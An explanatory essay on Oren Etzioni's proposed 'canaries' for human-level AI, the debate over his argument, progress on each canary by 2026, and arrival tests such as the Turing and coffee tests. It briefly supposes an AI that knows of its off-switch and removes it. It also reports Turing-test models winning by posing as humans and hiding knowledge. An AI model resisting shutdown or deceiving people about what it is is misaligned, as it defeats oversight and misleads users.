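# Oren Etzioni's canaries and other proposed markers of human-level AI

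## Etzioni's four canaries and the argument he built on them

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of mental work. Many writers also call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Researchers disagree about when either will arrive, and some have proposed markers, which are observable achievements that would show how near human-level AI is or that it already exists. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, named four such achievements in his essay "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" for *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. He argued that worry about superintelligence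 was premature until AI reached at least one of these achievements.

### What a marker is for

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive vary widely, so it is useful to have markers that tie decisions to something people can observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. It also cites leaders of AI laboratories who expect AGI within one to four years. The report advises governments to settle beforehand which events would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

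Researchers use markers in the same way to test their own beliefs. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants named the evidence that would change their minds, and coding ability came up eight times. One participant wanted to see a program write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code.

Three kinds of marker are in use. A canary is an achievement that comes before human-level AI and warns of it. Passing an arrival test would show that human-level AI already exists. A capability threshold is a stated level of some dangerous ability at which a developer or government should act, whatever else the system can do. For example, an AI that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would cross such a threshold even if it could not drive a car. Only a canary's value depends entirely on lead time, the interval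 between the achievement and the arrival of human-level AI.

### The four canaries

Etzioni wrote the essay because he was impatient with a debate he thought speculative. Books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a danger to humanity's survival, other researchers called the fear overblown, and neither side could prove its case. Etzioni wanted observations that would settle the matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote the fullest early reply. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know …"* (2020), his post on the web forum LessWrong, reprints the whole essay and answers it passage by passage.

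The first canary is a program that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni thought "machine learning" was a misnomer because people did most of the work. He compared the machines to baby penguins, which swallow fish their parents have caught and half digested. By contrast, a teenager who wants to drive turns her wish for independence into a plan to take lessons, notices that her parallel parking is weak, keeps track of what went wrong on each attempt and takes in what her instructor tells her.

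In Stanford HAI's October 2020 conversation *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni put the condition in engineering terms. The program would itself decide what to learn, label the data and formulate the loss function, the formula for scoring errors that training tries to minimize. In 2020 people did all of this and left the machine what he called the "last mile", the search for statistical regularities. His interviewer, John Etchemendy, thought this was the best of the four canaries.

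The second canary is self-driving cars. Etzioni was happy to see limited ones on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but for him the canary would die only when they could drive at human level. He stressed the atypical situations in which AI can fail catastrophically, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.

The third canary is an AI doctor. Software could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but Etzioni regarded this as only a narrow part of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. It would not have to pass for a human, but it would have to come close to human abilities across a wide range of tasks and in unforeseen circumstances.

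The fourth canary was a limited version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, or a system like it, would have to hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". Etzioni had told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do, but Alexa could not answer. His sentence follows the pattern of a Winograd schema, which contains an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves. Here "it" has to mean the trophy, since a bag cannot be too large to hold something.

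He refused to count victories at Go, poker or the video game Quake III. People had framed those problems and designed the solutions, he argued, so the credit for AlphaGo's defeat of human champions belonged to the team at DeepMind. AlphaZero, which taught itself world-class Go in a few hours, had not substantially widened its scope since 2017. The full Turing test failed for another reason: a machine that passed it would already be at human level, so the test could give no warning. (Etchemendy doubted even that, since programs that do well on it tend to be built to mislead. Etzioni replied that he had a far more methodical examination in mind, starting with the SAT, the American college admissions test.)

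The conditions are less exact than they look. "Human-level driving" does not specify which human, on which roads or in what weather. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Englander (2020), *New article from Oren Etzioni*, asked what percentage Etzioni wanted on his language test and what he would do when GPT-5 reached it. Another reader thought that the self-driving cars of 2020 could probably drive as well as a teenager who was texting.

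### The argument

Etzioni used the canaries to reach a conclusion about what deserved attention in 2020. The argument has five steps, some of which he left implicit:

1. A canary will die before human-level AI arrives.
2. People will recognise the death when they see it.
3. They will then have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.
4. No canary has died.
5. So alarm about superintelligence is a distraction from existing problems, such as AI's effect on employment and discrimination in credit scoring.

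The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed the essay as a "middle path" between people who think the danger is immediate and people who dismiss it. Critics did little to dispute the claim that every canary was still alive. Kokotajlo guessed that a program able to frame its own learning problems would probably not appear in the next ten years, and he agreed that AI doctors were far off, but he disagreed with what Etzioni inferred from this.

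### Would a canary die first?

Part of the first premise is true by definition. An AI that matches people across all mental work can do the thinking of a driver and a doctor, so those abilities will exist by the day it arrives. But the definition doesn't imply that any of them will exist even a year earlier.

That requires a reason to think that abilities arrive in a certain order. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argue that capabilities tend to come in sequence and that a few of them unlock many others, as the training methods behind deep learning did for image recognition, translation and speech. Their procedure is to have experts list the milestones on the way to an event, map which depend on which, and pick as canaries those that underpin many of the rest.

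Etzioni's first canary meets this standard well. A program that could frame its own learning problems might learn to drive or diagnose without a new team of engineers for each task. Driving and medicine are weaker canaries because it is hard to name much that depends on them. They look more like products of general ability than steps towards it, and they could easily arrive at the same time as human-level AI. They could even arrive later, because, as Englander pointed out, safety concerns might stop developers from deploying a capability they already had. Observers would then see no sign of it on the roads or in hospitals.

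A canary can also die without any progress toward general AI. One of the LessWrong readers imagined a company that needs 100 million hours of recorded driving and takes five years to collect them. The company then has a self-driving car, but the science of AI may not have advanced. Etzioni had made a similar complaint about Go, where human engineers framed the problem and the machine ran the result. He treated cars differently because driving demands life-critical decisions in real time in an unpredictable world. Another reader agreed, arguing that no car could be as safe as a sober driver without coping with objects it fails to recognise. If that is right, a specialised driving system would have to solve at least some of the general problem, though the two readers could not agree on how much.

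Fixed language tests raise the same doubt. A reader of Kokotajlo's reply noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, closing more than a quarter of the gap to the human score of about 92%. The reader offered this as a lesson in how progress can be surprising. A second reader argued that the format is so narrow that a system could reach the human score and still fail under an expert's questions.

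### Would there be time?

Etzioni's argument depends more on "ample time" than on any other phrase in the essay, but he didn't say how long that was or give any argument for it. Kokotajlo criticized this claim most strongly. The essay opens by asking what would show that superintelligence is "around the corner", and Kokotajlo objected that if a dead canary shows this, it cannot also show that there is a long time left to prepare. He agreed that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would mean that human-level AI was close, and for that reason he thought it would be a bad time to start preparing.

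Kokotajlo had found a real tension in the design. A harder achievement is a more reliable warning, but it is also likely to come later. Waiting for it is safe only if it leaves people enough time to notice the warning and then prepare. Etzioni's list of preparations was short, and Kokotajlo thought it naive. An off-switch is trivial to design for a system that does nothing to protect itself, as one LessWrong reader observed, and quite hard for a system that knows about the switch and can remove it. Other preparations have to be made early. For example, somebody must judge which current line of research is most likely to lead to an AGI that people can use safely, and that is of little use once one line has won.

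The same LessWrong reader compared Etzioni to a student who gets an assignment in August, due in March, and decides to start when it snows. Snow means that March is nearer, but the student learns little from it about how long the assignment will take and still has all the work to do.

Kokotajlo drew his own comparison, with epidemics, on 27 February 2020, when COVID-19 looked as if it might become a pandemic. He suggested that, by Etzioni's reasoning, a government could refuse to fund the Centers for Disease Control until a local outbreak began to spread, arguing that an outbreak always comes first and anything earlier is speculation. The comparison is unfair to Etzioni in one respect. Epidemics have a long history, so health agencies know roughly what they are preparing for, whereas in 2020 nobody knew that about superintelligence. But the comparison does show that a perfectly reliable warning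 can still come too late for anyone who has waited for it.

History does not settle how long the lead time would be. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell (2016) recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. Etzioni had an example that points the other way. In the 1950s a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and to some people human-level intelligence seemed just around the corner, but half a century later it had not come. The essay treats "ample" lead time as a finding, although precedents this different make it no more than a hope.

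### What a living canary shows

Etzioni told Etchemendy that if the canaries did not die, superintelligence was still hypothetical: "Decades, maybe even centuries out." Whether that follows depends on the canaries' diagnostic value, meaning how much more likely they are to die if superintelligence is near than if it is not.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the chance of human-level AI within ten years is 10%, and a strict marker would have appeared by now with 50% probability if human-level AI is that near and 1% probability if it is not. In 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit this description, human-level AI is near in 100, and the marker has appeared in 50 of those. Human-level AI is not near in the other 900, and the marker has appeared in 9 of those.

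An observer who sees the marker is in one of 59 worlds, and human-level AI is near in 50 of them, so the probability rises from 10% to about 85%. An observer who does not see it is in one of the other 941 worlds, and human-level AI is near in 50 of those too, so the probability falls only to about 5%. A strict marker can therefore be strong evidence that human-level AI is near, even though its absence offers little reassurance.

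The weak figure is the 0.5, which depends on the marker's lead time. If human-level AI is seven years away, a marker has already appeared only if it comes at least seven years ahead. Lowering the 10% to 1% would require the marker to have appeared in 91 of the 100 worlds where human-level AI is near, so it would almost always have to come many years in advance. The achievements Etzioni chose are too demanding for anyone to be sure they would come that early.

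He could answer that he had four canaries, all alive, but they are far from independent. If they were independent, and each had the same invented probabilities, four absences would take the 10% below 1%. By his own account, though, the car, the doctor and the conversation all require a machine to cope with things its makers did not foresee. A single missing breakthrough could therefore keep all three alive, and they could die in quick succession once it was made. Four living canaries are stronger evidence than one, but probably not much stronger.

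Etzioni must therefore have based his estimate of "decades, maybe even centuries" mostly on what he believed before he looked at the canaries. He has remained hard to impress. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026), he called AI agents "power tools" and said reliability was "still a ways off".

### Pascal's wager

Etzioni made a separate argument against preparing early. He wrote that theorists such as Bostrom want people to plan for very improbable disasters as though they were inevitable, because the consequences are too grave for the odds to matter. He likened this to the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held that it is rational to live as if the Christian God exists, since the punishment for being wrong is everlasting hell. Etzioni objected that infinitely bad consequences can be used to support contradictory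 beliefs. One can just as well imagine a god who punishes every Christian act with everlasting hell, and then the same reasoning would lead to the opposite of Pascal's conclusion.

That is a good objection to an argument from infinite losses, but Kokotajlo replied that the case for preparing does not depend on them. The chance that human-level AI would arrive soon might be small, he wrote, but it was much higher than the chance of a car accident today or of one's house burning down, and nobody calls wearing a seatbelt a Pascal's wager. The 5% left over in the illustration above is a similarly ordinary probability. Etzioni's comparison to Pascal's wager required a probability close to zero, and the fact that the canaries were still alive could not establish one.

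Englander was less sure that the line is easy to draw. He had researched the wager extensively and knew of no principled way to separate improbable disasters that deserve planning from those too improbable to consider. This would matter if AI turned out to be a borderline case.

Etzioni may also have been disputing a claim Bostrom did not make. As Dafoe and Russell pointed out in 2016, Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a breakthrough was near. He argued that the problem of control is hard enough that work on it should start early, whenever superintelligence arrives. Etzioni's earlier article had relied on a survey in which 67.5% of respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell, one of whom had given that answer in the survey, replied that by this logic one should ignore climate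 change too.

On the charge of distraction, the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. As Englander read the essay, Etzioni accepted that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if nobody did anything about it, and that it would follow soon after human-level AI. One LessWrong reader attributed most of the remaining disagreement to values, saying that Etzioni did not rank a threat to humanity's survival above nearly every present concern and worried more about losing AI's benefits to over-regulation. Etzioni did not want the subject dropped, either. By October 2020 he was telling Etchemendy that living canaries were no reason to "rest on our laurels", and recommending research on how people and machines can cooperate.

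## What has happened to the four canaries since 2020

By the end of 2026, machines could hold the kind of dialogue Etzioni had asked for, and they had partly met his condition for each of the other three canaries. How fully they had met each one depends on details he left open, such as which roads self-driving cars must handle and who must choose the problem a program learns to solve.

### Formulating learning problems

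Etzioni wanted a program that would decide what to learn, label the data and write the loss function itself. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, that does this on a small scale. Given a broad topic, the system proposes hypotheses about machine learning, writes code to test them, runs variations of each experiment, pursues the promising ones and writes up the results as a paper. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana sent three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

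The work in that paper is surprisingly close to Etzioni's wording. The program proposed adding a term to a neural network's loss function to make the network better at combining familiar parts into new wholes. It trained the network on artificial arithmetic expressions and found that the extra term did not help. So it had chosen something to learn, used data that came with the answers and altered the loss function. But people had supplied the workshop's theme and picked which papers to submit, and Sakana thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The AI Scientist was also answering a call for papers, whereas Etzioni's teenager was working towards something she wanted.

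Evidence from everyday research is broader but less direct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer, finish researchers' work without human help. In October 2026, they finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

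Researchers had already framed all of these tasks and decided to hand them over, so the percentages measure what happens after the step Etzioni cared about. The trend is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they had learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even without any improvement in the agents. It would understate the improvement if they had started delegating harder tasks. The researchers do value the help, and when surveyed about a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

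People still make most of the decisions about what to investigate. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was a small part of what OpenAI's agents did, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over a six-month period had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that people typically decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its own laboratory, saying that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

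The condition for this canary has therefore been partly met. Machines now do much of the engineering that Etzioni counted as human work, and on a narrow topic they can also choose the question.

### Self-driving cars

The self-driving canary required human-level driving, including in odd situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs enough driverless taxis for a serious comparison with human drivers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day.

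By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company put the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Loupia adds that the gap between Waymo and human drivers is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, which bears on Etzioni's worry about the wheelchair.

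A company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but in July the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The objection is fair, because Waymo has to report even small scrapes, many drivers never report theirs, and analysts must decide which crashes to compare and on which streets. Those choices could change the 68% figure considerably, but only very large errors would eliminate a threefold difference.

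Waymo's cars have also done worse than their average in some places and on some days. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the institute's result. Austin's school district also recorded at least 19 occasions in late 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, after which Waymo recalled its software. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that the outage had caused a backlog of these requests.

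Those staff are one of several supports that human drivers do without. Waymo also keeps its cars to areas it has prepared for and suspends service in severe weather, whereas a person with an ordinary licence can rent a car in an unfamiliar town and drive it into the mountains in January. For Etzioni, fewer accidents justified putting such limited cars on the road but did not trigger the canary. Waymo probably drives better than humans inside its service areas, but it does not yet match them at driving in general.

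### AI doctors

Etzioni's AI doctor had to do nearly all of a doctor's job, beginning with the interview. In the best-controlled test of the interview, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google hired actors to play patients in 159 scenarios (*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 2025). Using text chat, the actors consulted both a primary care physician and AMIE, a language model Google had trained for medical conversation, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of the 20 physicians. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

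Text chat suits a language model better than a doctor, who is used to seeing and hearing the patient. Cases played by actors also have known answers. A team from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston therefore tested AMIE with 100 real patients before their urgent-care appointments, and reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the doctors' final diagnosis. Graders who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the physicians', but found the physicians' plans for next steps more practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, and every patient went on to see a doctor.

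Other clinics use AI to check a clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that read their notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. This is good evidence of the model's medical knowledge, but the clinicians still diagnosed and treated the patients themselves.

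AI systems have even narrower permission to act without a doctor. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Renewing an existing prescription is among the most predictable things a doctor does. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

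AI has thus met the part of Etzioni's condition that involves talking to a patient and diagnosing the problem. There is much less evidence about the rest, such as following a patient through months of complications or noticing that everyone has misjudged the case. Some of the delay comes from law and caution, as Englander warned it might, so this canary is hard to interpret.

### Substantive dialogue

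The question that Alexa failed, about a trophy too large for a carry-on, goes back to a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In his first example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it's too large", and "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. A program that uses such a rule can be expected to score 50% when it is shown one sentence from each pair at random, while people score about 95%.

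The pairs were hard to write because the changed word must not give the answer away by itself. Levesque's rules exclude a sentence in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also exclude a sentence in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print. Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three pairs an hour.

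For several years the test looked hard. At a contest in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In May 2019 Kocijan and other researchers reached 72.5% on 273 of the schema sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%. Both teams took a language model trained on a huge quantity of text and trained it further on similar sentences. The November team worked at Etzioni's own Allen Institute for AI, so the institute had nearly solved the puzzle he put to Alexa three months before his essay appeared. Alexa's failure was therefore much weaker evidence about what AI could do than about a consumer product.

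Success also meant less than the designers had hoped. They had assumed that a program could not resolve the pronoun unless it knew that large things do not fit into small ones. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that this was wrong, because a model can learn enough patterns of language to choose correctly without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere. In 37 of the 273 sentences, a simple association was enough. For example, when a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody must get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof, because people repair roofs. When other researchers tightened the scoring and the training conditions, the models' results fell significantly. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for their choice.

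The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011, warning that the prize would attract "clever tricks" without advancing understanding. Kocijan and colleagues came to doubt that any collection of short questions could test common sense. They suggested asking for free-form answers about a long document, or having an examiner question the system interactively. That is close to Etzioni's actual condition. Even his trophy question went beyond a schema, because he asked Alexa what he should do without offering two answers to choose from.

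Today's models meet that condition. A consultation with AMIE is a long dialogue on a rich topic, and specialists preferred AMIE's consultations to those of physicians. Models have also caught up with people on written questions designed to trip them up. The SimpleBench Team assembled more than 200 such questions on space, time, social sense and trick wording. Nine people averaged 83.7% and the AI model Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the team has since crossed out its statement that people beat every model. When Kocijan and colleagues complained that language models often produce nonsense, they were describing the models of 2022.

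AI models still fail mostly at consistency and visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. Even a model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less there than on text.

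Each question in the exam began as one that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the results show where faults remain but exaggerate how often an ordinary user would encounter them. The results also concern single questions, not conversation, so they don't change the conclusion that Etzioni's fourth canary is dead. They are relevant, though, to a remark in his essay, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints, that AI was "decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child". Six years later, models can still miscount mugs, though they also help to prove famous theorems.

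### The order in which they gave way

Dialogue was the first of the four markers that AI met, between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and that of GPT-4 in March 2023. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, eight months after the essay, but it needed years of driving to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. AI began to meet the other two markers, the AI doctor and the program that frames its own learning problems, only in 2025.

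This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if the ability to frame learning problems made the other three possible. In practice, engineers taught machines to drive and to diagnose while people were still framing the problems. Progress on the canaries was also not independent, because large language models underlie the dialogue, the medical interviews and the research agents. Waymo's cars come from a separate and much older engineering effort, and their success is weaker evidence about AI in general.

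If human-level AI has not yet arrived, the dialogue canary has given almost four years of warning so far. That is only a minimum, but it supports Etzioni more than Kokotajlo's reply did. The learning canary may give less warning. Kokotajlo guessed in 2020 that it would probably not die within ten years, but a small version of the ability appeared in five.

Etzioni does not sound as though he thinks human-level AI is near. In the early 2026 conversation with GeekWire in which he called agents "power tools" and doubted their reliability, he also rejected the claim by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that people are witnessing the birth of a new digital species. He complained that an agent can save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. Kelly and colleagues later measured the same fault with their families of near-identical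 questions and found it much reduced in the best models but still present. Such unreliability is a sensible objection to a self-driving car or an AI doctor, because one bad answer can kill somebody. It is a weaker reason to think human-level AI is distant, since the dialogue canary died while the fault persisted, and people are unreliable too.

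## Tests for the arrival of human-level AI: Turing, coffee, employment and Marcus's challenges

An arrival test has to establish more than a canary does, because passing it should mean that a machine is already at human level. AI has passed the best-known of these tests, the Turing test, but the researchers who ran the experiment did not conclude that human-level AI had arrived. People who distrust conversation as evidence have proposed testing whether a machine can make coffee, hold a job or complete a list of difficult tasks.

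### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers usually run today, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

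Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this prediction was separate from the test, though later writers often took it as the pass mark. That would be a lenient pass mark, since a machine could pass even if interrogators identified it correctly 70% of the time.

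Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 students and 158 online workers. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. If they could not tell the two apart, they would choose the AI about half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they were not just guessing.

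Those results depended heavily on a prompt telling the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the models received only some background information and the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Jones and Bergen reasonably reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind. But they also accept that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human.

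Later experiments have weakened two objections, that the games were too short and that another language would expose the machine. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes, interrogators still chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt and then tested it in Finnish, which they expected to reveal it as a machine. After games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but judgments based on language, the most common clue, were wrong more often than right. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

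Stricter conditions can help the interrogators. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, paid testers a bonus for correct answers and found that 71% identified an AI with a persona prompt. However, the AI was a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so the result is weak evidence about the best models. They also describe an experiment without a time limit in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Speech is also harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified recorded dialogues correctly 73% of the time.

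The test's main flaw, which Etchemendy raised with Etzioni in their Stanford HAI conversation, is that it rewards deception. A program can change the subject whenever it has no sensible answer, and Etchemendy credited the intelligence behind such tricks to the programmers. The persona prompt gives his objection some support, and Jones has called the test "a game about lying for the models" (quoted in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*). Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so a machine may have to hide what it knows to win. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone cannot beat real people at seeming human, but they too suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

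Etzioni agreed that the Turing test as people usually run it measures gullibility. He wanted to give the machine the SAT first, including essays that had to be coherent and not just sound coherent, and then chat with it about films and the weather. A good model would now get past the exam, since OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT's reading, writing and mathematics sections in 2023. But Etzioni also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as people. A machine that never made such mistakes would have to fake them, which brings back the deception that Etchemendy disliked.

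### The coffee test

The coffee test requires a machine to have a body, whereas Turing kept the machine out of sight so that it would not lose for lack of one. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. AI researchers, including Ben Goertzel, later turned his remark into a test. A robot must enter an ordinary home it has never seen, find the coffee, a mug and the coffee machine, work out the controls and brew a cup without help.

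The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a robotic arm that can do much of the kitchen work in the coffee test. It takes spoken instructions, looks for a mug, opens drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and adjusts if somebody moves the mug. But it cannot enter a house and find the kitchen, and because the coffee comes from a jar, it does not have to work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine.

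The coffee test can be limited to planning by having a person carry out the physical steps. In one informal trial, a Londoner sent photographs of a flat to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and followed its typed instructions. Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle and cocoa for instant coffee, though a jar of instant coffee stood beside the cocoa. It never asked to see the whole kitchen, so it missed the real kettle. The Londoner got a cup of coffee, but only after giving Claude some help.

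Other people repeated the trial in their own homes with later models. GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one plausible mistake, omitting the instruction to open the kettle before turning on the tap. Another tester got poor results with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Claude repeatedly gave instructions to press something that was not the power button, then diagnosed the espresso machine as broken. These are anecdotes from different kitchens, some much easier than others, so they are not a basis for ranking the models. They do suggest that a good model can plan the task, but that poor vision can still ruin the attempt.

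Robots have begun to do other chores in unfamiliar homes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots using its π0.5 model to put dishes in sinks and tidy bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, expected household robots to remain "all demo and very little product" in 2026. None of these trials fully meets the coffee test, which requires one robot to do the whole job in a stranger's house without help.

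Even passing the coffee test would prove less than Wozniak's remark suggests, because engineers could train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it made excellent coffee and did nothing else. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because a system could match people at all mental work and still lack robotic hands dexterous enough to make coffee.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, wanted a measure that did not depend on a single task. In his 2005 *AI Magazine* essay "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he proposed measuring the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted engineers to raise that share by building general systems that could learn a job through teaching and practice, as people do, rather than by building a special program for every occupation.

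The employment test has two advantages over the coffee test. A machine cannot do thousands of different jobs with one narrow trick, and the result is a percentage, so people can watch it rise. But the test needs a fixed list of jobs. If machines take over a job completely, it disappears from any up-to-date list of human occupations, so the percentage could stay low however much work machines did. The list would also include roofing and nursing, so AI without a capable robot could not get a full score.

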